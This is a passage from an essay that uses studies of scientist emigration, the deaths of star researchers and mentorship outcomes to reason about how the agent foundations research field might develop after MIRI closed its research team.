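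In *Which Peers Matter?* (2015), George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied a larger exodus, the departure of many mathematicians from the former Soviet Union after 1992. Those who stayed produced less if they lost a very good co-author. But they tended to produce more when others in their specialty left, apparently because they had less competition for jobs and attention. Such competition would be weaker in a field short of people, though agent foundations is also short of money and posts.

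### After the death of a leading scientist

*Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues, compared the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly in mid-career with the co-authors of similar scientists who lived. After the death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The loss was greater for those who had worked on similar topics to the scientist who died. It was not noticeably greater for those who had worked nearby, which is consistent with Waldinger's finding about colleagues.

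A lasting fall of 5% to 8% is modest. These co-authors were mostly established researchers with their own laboratories, so they had other resources to draw on. Still, the fall suggests that the star had been supplying something they couldn't get from the literature, such as ideas or criticism.

A star scientist's early death can benefit their field even though it hurts their collaborators. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied 452 stars who died early and the small fields they had worked in. After the deaths, the stars' collaborators published much less in those fields, while everyone else published about 8% more. The newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were more likely than usual to be among the most cited.

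Outsiders seem to have stayed away while the star was alive. The star need not have kept them out, since a newcomer may not want to challenge someone so dominant. After the star's death, outsiders were less likely to enter if the star's close collaborators still had influence over journals or funding, or if the field was already tightly knit.

This is the best evidence for people who think a break could help agent foundations. Since MIRI closed its team, Dovetail has taken on its first fellows and Iliad has started a course, and neither follows MIRI's agenda closely. That is roughly what Azoulay and his colleagues would predict. But ARIA's money and the growing interest in AI safety could explain it just as well, and Kosoy and Altair both began their own research before the closure.

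The comparison is also weaker than it looks. When a star biologist died, many other biologists had the laboratories, grants and training to move into the field within a year or two, but very few people are in a similar position to take up agent foundations. MIRI's closure of its research team also didn't create the kind of opening a death does, because its leaders' pessimism gave outsiders a reason to stay away.

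Citations are also an imperfect measure of whether the new work was better. They have some connection to experiments in the life sciences, but in a small theoretical field, many newcomers citing each other would look like progress whether or not they understood the problem.

### Which students gained most from their mentors

Yifang Ma, Satyam Mukherjee and Brian Uzzi came closest to measuring unwritten knowledge itself in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (2020). Using records of nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, they grouped mentors with similar publications and reputations whose students had looked about equally promising. One mentor in each group later won a major prize. The study included only students whom this mentor had trained before winning, so the prize could not have attracted better ones.

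The future prizewinners' students were two to four times as likely as the matched students to win a prize, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become stars in their field. Ma and his colleagues think these mentors had an ability that did not show in their records, and that some of their students picked it up.

But they didn't observe anyone picking up tacit knowledge. They found a difference that publications and reputations could not explain, and tacit knowledge is one possible explanation. Another is that well-informed students may have known from gossip which mentor was doing the more exciting work. Mentors who went on to win prizes could also have nominated their former students for prizes later. Waldinger's design deals with selection better, because nobody chose to lose a professor, but it can't show which kind of student benefited most.

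Ma and his colleagues found that the most successful students worked on their own topics rather than continuing their mentor's research, and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with the mentor. This fits Christian Szegedy's experience with his own mentors, though the students in the study evidently learned something from their mentors before working independently. It may also be that the most able students were the ones who could work independently, in which case pushing an average student towards an original topic might not help.

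If the pattern holds in agent foundations, co-authoring a mentor's paper is weak evidence that a fellow has acquired taste, and Ngo's habit of letting fellows choose almost any question may be better training than giving them a list of projects. But fellows in a ten-week programme are just starting out, and at that stage even the independent students in the study were probably still doing what their supervisor suggested. A mentor could reasonably assign the first problem and let the fellow choose the second.

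More recent evidence suggests that a more successful mentor isn't always better. *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups*, which Yanmeng Xing and colleagues first circulated in 2022, also follows mentors and their students through academic family trees. Students from large research groups did better than those from small ones if they stayed in academia, but they were more likely to leave it. Students of very productive mentors were more likely to leave too. One plausible reason is that busy mentors have less time for each student. A group like CORAL, which was looking for its third researcher, is too small to lose most of its trainees and keep only the best, as a large biology department can.
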